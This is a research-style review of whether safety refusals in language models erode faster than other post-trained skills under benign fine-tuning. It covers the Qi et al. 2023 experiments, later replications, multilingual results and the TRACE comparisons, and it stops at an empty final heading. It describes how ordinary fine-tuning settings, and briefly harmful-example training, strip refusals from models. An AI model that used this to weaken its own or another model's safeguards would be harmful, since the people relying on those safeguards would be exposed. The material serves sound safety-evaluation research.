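# Does safety erode faster than other post-trained skills when a language model is fine-tuned on harmless data?

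## What post-training adds to a model and how later training can undo it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text, and its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights in two phases. In the first, pretraining, the network learns to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The leading models have been trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines on cheaper ways of training. The resulting model holds a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. It may well follow a question with another question, because questions in ordinary text often come in lists.

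Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In *Continual Learning for Large Language Models*, Wu, Luo and colleagues (2024) divide it into instruction tuning and alignment. In instruction tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with suitable responses. In alignment, people score the model's outputs, and developers train it to produce responses that score well. Post-training also includes safety training, where the model sees harmful requests paired with refusals. Post-training takes far less data than pretraining. Thinking Machines compares a terabit of model weights with a gigabit or a megabit of post-training data.

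Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller and usually narrower set of examples. Post-training is itself mostly fine-tuning, but "fine-tuning" more often refers to later training, such as when a company trains an assistant on its insurance claims or a researcher trains it on school mathematics. The assistant gets better at the new task, but it can get worse at what it learned in post-training, and it often begins to answer harmful requests that it used to decline. A drop in refusals alone doesn't show whether the weakness is specific to safety training or common to post-training as a whole.

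### The behaviours that post-training installs

Refusal is the trained habit of declining a harmful request. Instruction following is doing what a prompt asks, including meeting its requirements for length, format or wording. Some related conventions are so ordinary that users rarely notice them: answering the question once, stopping, and giving the answer in the form requested. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, had to supply these conventions when they tested models that had only been pretrained. They put worked examples in the prompt solely to teach the answer format, and they set stop sequences because the models sometimes continued into further questions.

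Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Of the answers a model gives with 70 percent confidence, about 70 percent should be correct. It is doubtful that calibration comes from post-training. Abstention is saying "I don't know" or that a question has no answer. It prevents some wrong answers but also loses some correct ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor on factual questions, and gave both more correct answers and more wrong ones.

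### Harmless data and forgetting

Benign fine-tuning is further training on data with no harmful content, by someone who does not intend to weaken safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, also require that the data contain no demonstrations of refusal. Each example pairs a prompt x with a response y, and training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of −log π(y | x), where π is the probability that the model gives to the response. The same weights also produce refusals, so an update that makes a mathematical solution more likely may also change the model's reply to a request for a bomb recipe. The objective has no term for refusals, so it does not penalise that change.

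Machine-learning researchers have long used the term catastrophic forgetting for the loss of earlier learning caused by later training on something else. Wu and colleagues describe a form they call cross-stage forgetting, in which an instruction-tuned model gets worse at following instructions after further pretraining on new documents. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on mathematics, sentiment classification and code made Llama 2 and Mistral models answer more harmful requests, and it classifies this loss of refusals as catastrophic forgetting too. If that classification is right, refusals differ from other forgotten skills only if they are lost sooner or to a greater extent.

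The threshold for calling forgetting catastrophic is a matter of convention. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) set it at a drop of more than 12 percentage points in the average over nine kinds of test, and call a drop of more than 2 points mild. Such an average can hide a large loss of safety. Two of the nine kinds of test concern safety, and if scores on one of them fell by 60 points while the other eight stayed the same, the average would drop by less than 7 points, which they would still count as mild. Harmon and colleagues point out that a wrong answer after training doesn't always mean knowledge has been erased, because the model may be failing to retrieve knowledge that its weights still hold.

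### Steps, learning rates and LoRA

Training proceeds in optimization steps. At each step, the program takes a batch of examples, computes how to change the weights to make the desired responses more likely, and updates the weights once. The batch size is the number of examples in a batch, and an epoch is one pass through the whole dataset. Guo and colleagues trained on 100 examples in batches of 20 for five epochs, which is five steps per epoch and 25 in total. Their largest runs used 5,000 examples with the same settings and took 1,250 steps.

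The learning rate scales the size of each update. Under Adam, a widely used update rule, each step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate, so 25 steps at a rate of 0.00005 could change it by about 0.00125 if every step went in the same direction. More steps can therefore partly make up for a smaller rate. Batch size also matters, because smaller batches mean more steps for the same number of epochs.

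How much a model forgets depends a good deal on these settings. Joshi and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen2.5-7B on the same tool-use examples. The copy trained with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but kept 9.27 points more of its earlier abilities. Stopping sooner is no substitute for adjusting the settings, because catastrophic forgetting began early in their runs. A claim that safety collapses after 100 examples therefore means little without the batch size, number of epochs and learning rate.

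Full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the weights and trains a small addition to them. A weight matrix W becomes W + (α/r)BA, where A and B are two thin matrices, r is their rank (their shorter dimension) and α is a fixed scaling constant. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights. LoRA at rank 32 trains about 262,000 numbers for that matrix, or 1.6 percent as many. B is zero at first, so the model starts out unchanged.

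LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning, a finding that *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* extends, but the comparison is easy to get wrong because the two methods need different learning rates. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. A LoRA run at 0.0002 is therefore not four times as harsh as a full run at 0.00005, and saying that a behaviour erodes "at a smaller learning rate" makes sense only within one method.

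### How researchers score each behaviour

Attack success rate (ASR) is the percentage of harmful test requests that a model answers harmfully, so lower is better. Guo and colleagues gave each model the harmful prompts in HEx-PHI and had GPT-4o mini judge whether each reply was unsafe. Subtracting the ASR from 100 gives a refusal score where higher is better, which can be set beside scores for other skills. However, this score also counts gibberish and evasive replies as successes if the judge doesn't mark them unsafe.

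*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark that needs no judge because a program can check whether a reply follows the instructions. Its 541 prompts contain 25 types of instruction, such as writing 450 to 500 words, using no commas, or putting the entire output in JSON (a data format). The strict score checks the reply as it stands. The loose score also passes a reply that complies once the program has removed bold and italic marks, the first line or the last line, so an opening such as "Sure, here it is" need not cause a failure. Either score can be reported as the percentage of instructions followed or the percentage of prompts in which every instruction was followed. Under strict scoring, GPT-4 got 83.57 percent by the first measure and 76.89 percent by the second, so an apparent gap between two papers may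 come only from a difference in counting.

Conversational quality has no such checker, so it is usually measured by a judged win rate. A person or a strong model compares two replies to the same prompt, one from the tested model and one from a fixed baseline model, and the win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. Zhou and colleagues write that human judging is slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and that a judging model with serious limitations gives misleading verdicts.

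To compute calibration error, researchers group a model's answers by confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. If answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 60 percent of the time, the gap is 30 points. To measure abstention, researchers count how often a model declines questions it cannot answer, and they should also count how often it declines questions it can answer.

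The way a test collects answers can affect the score as much as the questions do. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, can be scored by checking which option the model gives the highest probability, so the model doesn't have to write anything. In *InstructReplay* (2026), the small model SmolLM3-3B fell from 71 to 9 percent on IFEval, which tests instruction following in written answers, after fine-tuning on recent biomedical articles. Fine-tuning of this kind barely changed MMLU scores, which were based on option likelihood. Joshi and colleagues also saw most of the damage in written answers. Because refusals are always written out, they will tend to look fragile next to a multiple-choice score, as will instruction following, code and mathematics.

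### The retained share

Scores on different scales need a common measure before anyone can rank their losses. One such measure is the retained share, the part of a behaviour's original score above its floor that survives fine-tuning:

R = (score after − floor) / (score before − floor)

The floor is the score of a model that lacks the behaviour. On a multiple-choice test with four options, that is 25 percent, the score expected from guessing. If a model scores 85 percent on such a test before fine-tuning and 55 percent after, it has lost 30 of its 60 points above the floor, so R = 0.5. Dividing 55 by 85 without first subtracting the floor would overstate the share that survived as 65 percent.

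The floor is less certain for refusal than for the exam. Suppose the invented model gave no harmful reply to 95 percent of harmful requests before fine-tuning and to 50 percent after. With a floor of zero, R is 0.53, and refusal has held up slightly better than the exam. With a floor of 15 percent, R is 0.44, and refusal has held up worse. Both floors are plausible. A model with no safety training might answer every request, but it might also misread some or reply with something too feeble to count as harmful. The highest ASR that Guo and colleagues report is 85.7 percent, so even in their worst case the judge did not count about 14 percent of replies as harmful.

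A better floor would come from a model that had all the same post-training except the safety part. Anthropic mentions that a "helpful-only" version without safeguards exists during training, but researchers who work with publicly released models usually don't have one. Instruction following has a milder version of the same problem, because a reply that happens to be short satisfies an instruction to use fewer than 487 words.

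Harmon and colleagues measure forgetting differently, question by question. They count the questions that a model got right before a stage of training and wrong after it, and separately those that went from wrong to right. An average score shows only the difference between the two counts, so a model that forgets a tenth of a test and gains another tenth looks untouched. Lucky guesses produce flips of their own, and the method subtracts the number that chance would yield. With k options, the expected share of right-to-wrong flips from guessing is

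(1 − accuracy before) / (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

Suppose accuracy on a four-option multiple-choice test falls from 80 to 70 percent and no question goes from wrong to right. Raw forgetting is then 10 points, of which guessing accounts for 2, leaving 8. Harmon and colleagues print "about 6%" for this case, but their formula gives 8. The correction assumes that a model guesses uniformly among the options on questions it cannot answer, and that its guesses before and after the later training are independent.

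On multiple-choice tests, this approach is closely related to the retained share, R. Harmon and colleagues estimate the share of questions a model truly knew as (k × accuracy − 1) / (k − 1), where k is the number of answer choices, and treat the value before training as the most it could forget. Dividing the value after training by the value before gives R with the floor at chance. Refusals have no k, so the chance correction doesn't apply, but counting flips still helps. A model that starts out refusing nearly every harmful request can gain almost no new refusals, so the fall in its average reflects nearly all of its forgetting. A model at 70 percent on IFEval can gain new successes while losing old ones, and its average then understates the loss.

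### What a fair comparison needs

To test whether safety is especially fragile, refusal should be compared with another skill learned in post-training. Suppose fine-tuning cuts refusals by half and a general-knowledge score by a tenth. The knowledge came mostly from pretraining on trillions of tokens, while the refusals came from a brief stage at the end, so the difference may show only that late, light training wears off first.

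The skill compared with refusal must also be equally absent from the fine-tuning data. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned on Alpaca and Dolly, two instruction-tuning collections. Training on such data reinforces instruction following in every example but never refusal. Worked mathematics problems come closer to leaving out both, although they still show the model a question followed by an answer.

Both behaviours should be measured at several checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the same run. If both have fallen to their lowest level by the end, a single final test will not show which reached it first. Comparing separate runs is not much better unless their settings match, because forgetting varies widely with learning rate and batch size.

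"Faster" could mean three things. Refusals might fall below some threshold, say half of what post-training added, in fewer steps than other skills do at the same learning rate. In runs of equal length, they might erode at a lower learning rate than instruction following does. Or they might show a larger loss after the same amount of training, which is all that one test before and one test after can establish. These measures can disagree. For example, refusals could start to slip at step 5 and level off with most of them intact, while answer format holds until step 50 and then collapses. Looking for the first sign of damage would then suggest that refusals eroded faster, while testing only at step 1,000 would suggest that answer format did.

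## Safety loss after harmless fine-tuning: the 2023 experiments and later checks

The best-known evidence that harmless fine-tuning weakens refusal comes from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, they took two assistants that rarely complied with harmful requests, fine-tuned them on ordinary instruction data and tested them again. One was Llama-2-7b-Chat, a Meta model whose weights anyone can download. The other was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's own service.

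### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues used three datasets. Alpaca has about 52,000 instructions with answers written by an older OpenAI model. Dolly has about 15,000 examples written by employees of the company Databricks. LLaVA-Instruct has 80,000 examples about images, so they first joined Llama-2 to an image encoder, a network that turns pictures into input for a language model. They searched for sensitive phrases in the other two datasets and removed 1,902 examples from Alpaca and 387 from Dolly, which left little in the data that could train the model to refuse.

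Each run lasted one epoch. The Llama-2 runs used full fine-tuning with the officially recommended batch size of 128 and learning rate of 0.00002. At that batch size, one epoch takes about 390 steps on Alpaca and 114 on Dolly. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only adjustable setting was the number of epochs.

The test used HEx-PHI, a collection of 330 harmful instructions, with 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, such as malware, fraud and tailored financial advice. (Guo and colleagues later used the same collection.) GPT-4 read the company's policy, the instruction and the model's reply, then scored the reply from 1 (declining) to 5 (doing everything the user asked). The harmfulness rate is the share of replies that scored 5. This measure is stricter than most attack success rates because it excludes replies that scored 4, which contain plainly prohibited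 content but don't quite deliver what the user wanted.

Four of the researchers scored 400 replies themselves to check the judge. Their agreement with it, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.54 on the five-point scale and 0.79 when replies were simply classed as harmful or not. The judge was therefore better at detecting harm than at rating how harmful a reply was, and the harmfulness rate depends on those ratings.

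| Model | Training data | Mean score before | Mean score after | Harmfulness rate before | Harmfulness rate after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 1.29 | 2.47 | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 1.25 | 2.11 | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 1.05 | 1.79 | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 1.05 | 1.61 | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 1.05 | 1.95 | 0% | 18.8% |

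A model's starting figures differ slightly between datasets because each dataset had its own system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), which Qi and colleagues kept the same before and after training. Harm rose in all five cases. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-2 fully carried out about 40 of the 330 instructions, up from 2, so most of its safety training evidently still worked. The damage also varied by category, and malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker ones. Qi and colleagues suspect that the original safety data covered some categories better than others.

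### Learning rate, batch size and epochs

Qi and colleagues then varied the fine-tuning settings for Llama-2 on Alpaca. The harmfulness rates after one epoch are below, with step counts calculated from the dataset size.

| Batch size | Steps (approx.) | Learning rate 0.00002 | Learning rate 0.00005 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 3,130 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
| 32 | 1,570 | 20.6% | 37.9% |
| 64 | 780 | 15.8% | 31.5% |
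| 128 | 390 | 16.1% | 34.2% |

Multiplying the learning rate by 2.5 roughly doubled the share of harmful replies at every batch size. Smaller batches also generally led to more harmful replies, though not between batch sizes of 64 and 128. At the lower learning rate, that exception was a difference of one reply out of 330.

Qi and colleagues suggest that high learning rates and small batches make the updates larger and less stable. Small batches also mean more steps, and the table can't separate the two effects, but their runs with more epochs help a little. After five epochs at a batch size of 128 and the lower learning rate, or about 1,950 steps, the harmfulness rate was 13.0 percent. After one epoch at a batch size of 32, which takes fewer steps, it was 20.6 percent. The number of steps alone therefore can't explain the difference, although the longer run also saw each example five times.

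Training for more epochs did not reliably make the models more harmful. Llama-2 gave fully harmful answers to 16.1 percent of the instructions after one epoch, 16.7 percent after three and 13.0 percent after five. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 31.8, 27.3 and 23.0 percent. The proposed reason is overfitting, in which a model learns its training examples too closely and gets worse at answering anything else, including harmful requests. A cruder measure in the same paper, which searches each reply for stock phrases of refusal and ignores quality, partly supports this. By that measure, GPT-3.5 Turbo failed to refuse 44.6 percent of the instructions after one epoch, 37.9 percent after three and 37.3 percent after five. Between the third and fifth epochs, the refusal rate barely changed while fully harmful answers became rarer, which fits a loss of quality. Between the first and third, however,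 the model seems to have gone back to refusing somewhat more often.

LoRA did not reduce the safety loss here. Llama-2 reached 25.2 percent when fine-tuned on Alpaca with LoRA, against 16.1 percent with full fine-tuning in the main experiment. But the LoRA run used a batch size of 16, and full fine-tuning at that size reached 23.6 percent, so the two methods were close.

### What happened to the other abilities

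These results would be good evidence that refusal is unusually fragile if safety alone had declined. The paper's main text says that the fine-tuned models kept sound abilities on harmless tasks. But for models trained on harmless data, the only evidence for this in Appendix C is one score for one model, and that score fell.

The test was MT-Bench, which rates the quality of replies to open-ended requests from 1 to 10. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 before fine-tuning and 6.68 after one epoch of Alpaca. Qi and colleagues call the drop "non-trivial" but note that the model was still about as good as Llama-2-13b-chat, which scored 6.65. They had expected some decline, since OpenAI had already given the model high-quality instruction tuning and preference training, and another round on a different instruction dataset could easily make it worse.

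The retained share, R, measures both losses on the same scale. Fully harmful replies rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent, so the share of instructions that did not get a fully harmful reply fell from 94.5 to 68.2 percent. With a floor of zero, R is 0.72. A more realistic floor is about 8 percent, because GPT-3.5 Turbo gave fully harmful replies to 91.8 percent of the instructions after training on 100 openly harmful examples. With that floor, R is 0.70.

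On MT-Bench, which skill looks more fragile depends on the score used as the floor. If the floor is 1, the lowest possible score, R is 0.81 and refusal looks more fragile than conversational quality. But a model that had lost all its post-training would probably still score above 1. Alpaca-13b, a pretrained model that had received only the Alpaca training, scored 4.53. With that score as the floor, R is 0.62 and conversational quality looks more fragile.

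So this experiment doesn't show that safety eroded more than conversational quality. It may not even show that GPT-3.5 Turbo forgot how to converse well, since the model may simply have learned Alpaca's weaker style of answering. Qi and colleagues reported no conversational quality score for Llama-2 after harmless training. In a comparison published the same month, October 2023, other skills fell further than safety.

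### Forgetting, or a conflict with helpfulness

Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is catastrophic forgetting of the original safety training. The other is that developers have to balance helpfulness against harmlessness, and fine-tuning on data that reward only helpfulness shifts the model towards answering every request.

If safety erodes because the model forgets it, other post-trained behaviours that the new data don't exercise should fade too. If it erodes because safety conflicts with helpfulness, only refusal should weaken, and the loss should be worst with data in which the assistant complies with every request. Alpaca, Dolly and LLaVA-Instruct are all datasets of this kind, so safety loss after training on them fits either explanation.

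Mixing safety examples into the fine-tuning data also doesn't settle whether safety erodes because the model forgets it or because the data rewards only helpfulness. When Qi and colleagues added 250 safety examples to Alpaca, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after fine-tuning was 21.8 percent instead of 31.8 percent. With 1,000 examples, it was 22.1 percent. Practicing refusals should help just as much under either explanation.

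### How much the scores vary

Qi and colleagues report one figure for each setting and don't indicate how much it would vary if they trained the model again. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured this variation in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained a Llama model with one billion weights and a Mistral model with seven billion on Dolly and on an equally large sample of Alpaca. They used LoRA for five epochs and repeated each run with five random seeds, which determine chance elements of training such as the order of the examples. They then measured the share of the 440 unsafe instructions in SORRY-Bench that each model fulfilled.

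Harmful compliance rose substantially in every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase varied by chance. After four epochs on Dolly, two copies of the Llama model that differed only in the seed could score 73 and 82 percent. Results also varied when Fraser and colleagues repeated the same test on a single fine-tuned model, because these models choose their words partly at random. Raising the temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 0.7 made the Llama models more harmful on average and had no clear effect on the Mistral models.

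A spread of nine points is smaller than the increases in the 2023 table, so the main finding still holds. But it is larger than many of the smaller differences, such as those between one epoch and five for Llama-2 or between Alpaca and Dolly. Fraser and colleagues found that harm kept rising or held steady over five epochs, whereas Qi and colleagues saw declines.

The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but they may have been only pretrained, because the download pages it links to lack the word "Instruct" that Meta and Mistral put in the names of their post-trained versions. If so, the models had little safety training to lose, and part of the rise would come from text predictors learning to answer questions. The variation between seeds is informative either way.

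The same doubt applies to their most interesting experiment. Fraser and colleagues kept the questions from Dolly and Alpaca but replaced the answers with ones the Llama model had written itself. Training on these did far less damage, and one epoch of the Dolly version even made the model slightly safer. They conclude that new content causes the harm, not fine-tuning itself. The rewritten data still showed an assistant answering one question after another, so a learned habit of complying can't explain the whole loss. But a model already assigns high probability to its own answers, so training on them changes the weights less, and smaller changes should do less damage whatever causes the safety loss.

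Fraser and colleagues found the opposite for a newer OpenAI model, GPT-4o-mini, which was safer on average after fine-tuning than before. According to OpenAI's training log, the company checked each model against its usage policies before releasing it to the customer, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI had built in safeguards. The 2023 figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo are therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI's service did by 2025.

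The choice of test can affect the result more than the random seed does. Qi and colleagues counted 16.1 percent of their Alpaca-trained Llama-2's replies as harmful on their own test, but only 5.2 percent on AdvBench, another set of harmful instructions, where they checked replies for refusal phrases. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes software for measuring and repairing safety losses, reports a larger gap for one model fine-tuned on medical data, which scored 0.795 on HarmBench and 0.221 on AdvBench.

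Whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe can depend on the test. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama model with eight billion weights was much less harmful on SORRY-Bench after training on school mathematics, but more harmful on BeaverTails-Intent.

Newer models also lose safety after harmless fine-tuning. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) repeats the Dolly experiment on Llama-3.1-8B and on Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and reports a substantial increase in harmfulness for all three. These runs used LoRA at a learning rate of 0.0005, five times the rate in the 2023 LoRA run on Alpaca. *SafeTune* found that refusal rates often fell after one epoch of harmless LoRA training, by an amount that depended on both the model and the subject of the data.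 The largest drop was 64.5 percentage points.

### Nine languages

The widest of the later checks varied the language of the training data. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini write 1,000 harmless English examples in the style of Dolly and translate them into eight other languages, including Chinese and Irish. They used each version to train six post-trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, two sizes each of Llama-3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma-3. They tested 357 models, including repeats and variations, on SORRY-Bench in English and in the language of the training data.

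The results for the smallest model of each family show that a single rule could cover very little. These are the percentages of harmful English requests that the models fulfilled before training and after one epoch in each of three languages.

| Model | Before | After English data | After Portuguese data | After Hindi data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-1B | 30.2 | 65.5 | 72.0 | 76.8 |
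| Llama-3.2-1B | 34.5 | 38.4 | 49.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 83.2 | 69.8 | 72.5 | 36.5 |

Gemma lost most of its refusals. Llama lost only a few after English training. Qwen refused few harmful requests to begin with. After fine-tuning, it complied with fewer harmful requests, but apparently because it was breaking down, since it also complied with fewer harmless ones.

After training on Portuguese data, the larger Gemma model fulfilled four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, which is the fourfold rise that Hawkins and colleagues report in their abstract. English data hardly changed its behaviour in English, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the problem. Before fine-tuning, models usually complied less in other languages than in English, and Hawkins and colleagues suggest that improved language skills may account for part of the increase.

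When Hawkins and colleagues cut the LoRA scaling factor α/r from 8 to 2, Gemma-3-1B complied with 44.1 percent of harmful requests after fine-tuning on English data, instead of 65.5 percent. When training ran much longer, to five epochs, compliance often fell to zero, which they attributed to the models' abilities collapsing rather than to better safety. This makes overfitting a more believable explanation for the 2023 declines, at least as a possible cause.

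Hawkins and colleagues also conclude that the loss of safety is largely independent of changes in general ability. They measured ability mainly with TinyMMLU, a shortened version of MMLU, and a multiple-choice score is weak evidence about other post-trained behaviours.

The paper's appendix allows a closer comparison because it also reports how often the models complied with harmless requests. For Gemma-3-1B, this rate barely changed while compliance with harmful requests rose sharply. The larger Llama model came to comply with more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. But complying with a harmless request is an easy test, since a reply can pass while ignoring the requested length or format, and the models had practised complying in every training example.

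Neither this study nor the earlier two tracked refusal during training alongside a second post-trained behaviour that was equally absent from the new data. Fraser and colleagues came closest. They saved a copy of each model after every epoch, 150 in all, but ran only safety tests on them. Running an instruction-following test such as IFEval on the same copies would have shown which behaviour declined first.

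## Two comparisons in which other skills fell further than safety

In October 2023, the same month Qi and colleagues published their results, Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported almost the opposite pattern in *TRACE*. They trained chat models on one harmless task after another, and arithmetic and instruction following fell steeply while safety barely moved. A 2026 survey of fine-tuned models released online also found larger losses in general ability than in safety. If these results hold up, refusals don't always erode first. But both safety tests had weaknesses that could have hidden a loss of safety.

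### Eight tasks in a row

Wang and colleagues trained each of five chat models, including Llama-2-Chat with 7 and 13 billion weights, on eight tasks in a fixed order, with 5,000 examples per task. The tasks were judging the stance of Chinese social-media posts, classifying central-bank statements by the interest-rate policy they favour, summarising council meetings, completing Python code, answering school science questions, solving two sets of arithmetic problems, and simplifying German news.

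Full fine-tuning used a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 128 and one or five epochs per task, or about 1,100 steps. It took nearly three times as many steps as Qi and colleagues' one epoch of training on Alpaca, at half the learning rate.

Wang and colleagues defined three measures of what the models lost. The first, the General Ability Delta, is the average change in score over M general tests:

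Δ = (1/M) × Σ (score after − score before)

The Instruction Following Delta and the Safety Delta use the same formula on their own sets of tests. In practice, Wang and colleagues calculated only the first of the three deltas this way. For the other two, they had GPT-4 compare the fine-tuned model's replies with the original model's, and used the win rate as a stand-in.

These are the general scores for Llama-2-13B-Chat.

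| Test | How the test takes answers | Before | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (grade-school maths) | Written | 43.1 | 2.1 | 24.7 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) | Written | 49.7 | 19.5 | 39.0 |
| TyDiQA (questions in many languages) | Written | 27.7 | 32.3 | 26.9 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | Option likelihood | 54.6 | 41.9 | 50.6 |
| BoolQ (reading) | Option likelihood | 81.5 | 82.1 | 69.0 |
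| PIQA (common sense) | Option likelihood | 78.2 | 77.2 | 78.0 |

In the paper's abstract, the maths score falls from 28.8 to 2 percent, but the original score is 43.14 in both the results table and the appendix. The discrepancy makes little difference here, since with a floor of zero the retained share is 0.07 by the abstract's figures and 0.05 by the table's.

The General Ability Delta was −13.3 points for this model but only −2.6 for the 7-billion-weight version. That version's maths score fell from 26.1 to 3.5, but gains in reading and in other languages offset most of the loss.

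### How much of the fall was a change in the form of answers

Some of the reasoning scores fell further than lost reasoning can explain. Web of Lies and Navigate, two of the BIG-Bench Hard puzzles, have yes-or-no answers, so a model that guessed "yes" or "no" would score about 50 percent. After full fine-tuning, the 13-billion-weight model's score fell from 92.4 to 4.4 percent on Web of Lies and from 65.6 to 4.0 percent on Navigate. Most of its replies must have taken a form that the scoring program didn't recognise.

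The scores on the training tasks contain an even clearer case. After four tasks, the smaller Llama model classified 65.8 percent of the central-bank statements correctly. After it trained on the science questions, that score dropped to zero. After the next task, arithmetic, the score was back at 59.5 percent, although the model had not seen another central-bank statement. The two Vicuna models' scores also fell to zero at the same point and recovered.

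The likely reason is that the science task asks for an answer with reasons. *SAE-FD* (2026), a later paper that uses the same eight tasks, explains that a reply to the central-bank task earns credit only if it matches the reference answer exactly, so a correct letter followed by an explanation scores zero. The model evidently could still classify the statements, but it lost and then regained the habit of answering with only a letter.

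Wang and colleagues drew a related conclusion about the maths loss. Reasoning scores rose after the science task and fell after the others, including the arithmetic tasks, whose training answers were numbers without working. When they had GPT-4 add worked reasoning to the training data, the smaller model scored 12.7 points higher on GSM8K than with ordinary sequential training. So maths may have fallen further than safety partly because the models had stopped showing their working. That would still be a loss of something post-training encourages, but not necessarily of arithmetic ability.

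### The safety comparison

Instruction following is the fairer comparison for safety. Wang and colleagues measured it with 475 open-ended prompts, such as requests for emails and questions from web forums. GPT-4 compared each pair of replies twice, once in each order, and picked the more helpful one or declared a tie. Replies from the fully fine-tuned model won 12 percent of the comparisons, tied 30 percent and lost 58 percent.

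They tested safety with 178 prompts that ask for hateful content, and GPT-4 judged which reply in each pair was less harmful. They found that most pairs tied, and concluded that training on general tasks leaves safety largely unaffected.

In *Sculpting Subspaces*, Nayak, Killamsetty and colleagues (2025) followed the same protocol with Llama-2-7B-Chat and reported the full breakdown. All figures are percentages of comparisons with the original model.

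| Training method | Instruction following: win / tie / loss | Safety: win / tie / loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full fine-tuning | 14 / 34 / 53 | 0 / 98 / 2 |
| Replay | 10 / 18 / 72 | 0 / 88 / 12 |
| LoRA | 3 / 4 / 94 | 0 / 86 / 14 |
| Nayak and colleagues' method | 24 / 56 / 20 | 18 / 78 / 4 |

Replay mixes some earlier training data into each new task. The method in the last row splits every weight matrix into directions ranked by strength (its singular value decomposition) and limits changes to the strongest ones. It replaces the ordinary training update G with G − UUᵀGVVᵀ, where U and V hold the strongest output and input directions. It uses no safety data and has no term for refusals, so any protection it gives to safety comes from limiting forgetting in general.

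This table can't be counted as a full replication, because its first three rows may be the 2023 results. In a separate table of accuracy on the eight tasks, the figures that Nayak and colleagues give for the competing methods match ones that Wang and colleagues had already published. Only the last row above is certainly new, but it repeats the main pattern. Even with the protective method, the GSM8K score fell from 26.1 to 7.7 percent, a retained share of 0.30, while the judge found the new model more harmful on only 4 percent of the prompts.

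### Whether the safety result can be trusted

The win and loss rates for the two skills are not on the same scale. A pairwise comparison counts how often a reply is worse, not by how much, so a model that became slightly less helpful on every prompt would lose every comparison. On the safety prompts, the original Llama model nearly always declined, so a new reply that did no harm would normally tie. Losses of 53 percent for instruction following and 2 percent for safety therefore don't mean that instruction following eroded 26 times as much.

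A tie also doesn't require a refusal. Several training tasks taught the models to answer with a single letter or number. A model that responds to a request for a racist joke with "B" has written nothing harmful. GPT-4, the judge, was instructed to consider only harm, so it should call that response a tie with a polite refusal.

The table offers some evidence against this explanation. The LoRA model lost nearly every comparison of helpfulness but also had the most safety losses, about 25 prompts out of 178, so its replies were not all harmlessly short. The model trained with the protective method could still write replies about as useful as the original's, and it too was rarely more harmful. Brevity is therefore less likely to explain the whole result, though it could still explain the result for the fully fine-tuned model. A count of explicit refusals would settle the question.

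GPT-4, the judge, rated the last model's replies less harmful than the original's on 18 percent of the prompts. This is surprising because the original, Llama-2-Chat, seldom complied with harmful requests, which left little room for improvement. GPT-4 may have favored some replies for their tone or wording.

The test was also narrow, since all 178 prompts concerned hateful content and none covered areas such as malware and fraud, where Qi and colleagues had found safety weaker. It included no model with known safety damage as a check, so the 98 percent tie rate could mean that safety had survived or that the test rarely detects its loss.

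The difference in training data may matter more than any of this. The eight tasks here mostly call for labels, numbers, code and summaries, so they give a model much less practice in complying with open-ended requests than Alpaca or Dolly does. If that practice weakens refusals, both 2023 results could be right.

Among the three ordinary methods in the table, instruction-following losses rise from 53 to 72 to 94 percent, and safety losses rise in the same order, from 2 to 12 to 14. This would fit a common cause, with the same forgetting damaging both skills and safety being more resistant to it, but three runs are too few to establish a relationship. Maths losses did not follow that order. LoRA damaged instruction following the most but preserved much more of the GSM8K score than full fine-tuning did, so the other skills don't all erode together.

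### Fine-tuned models from public repositories

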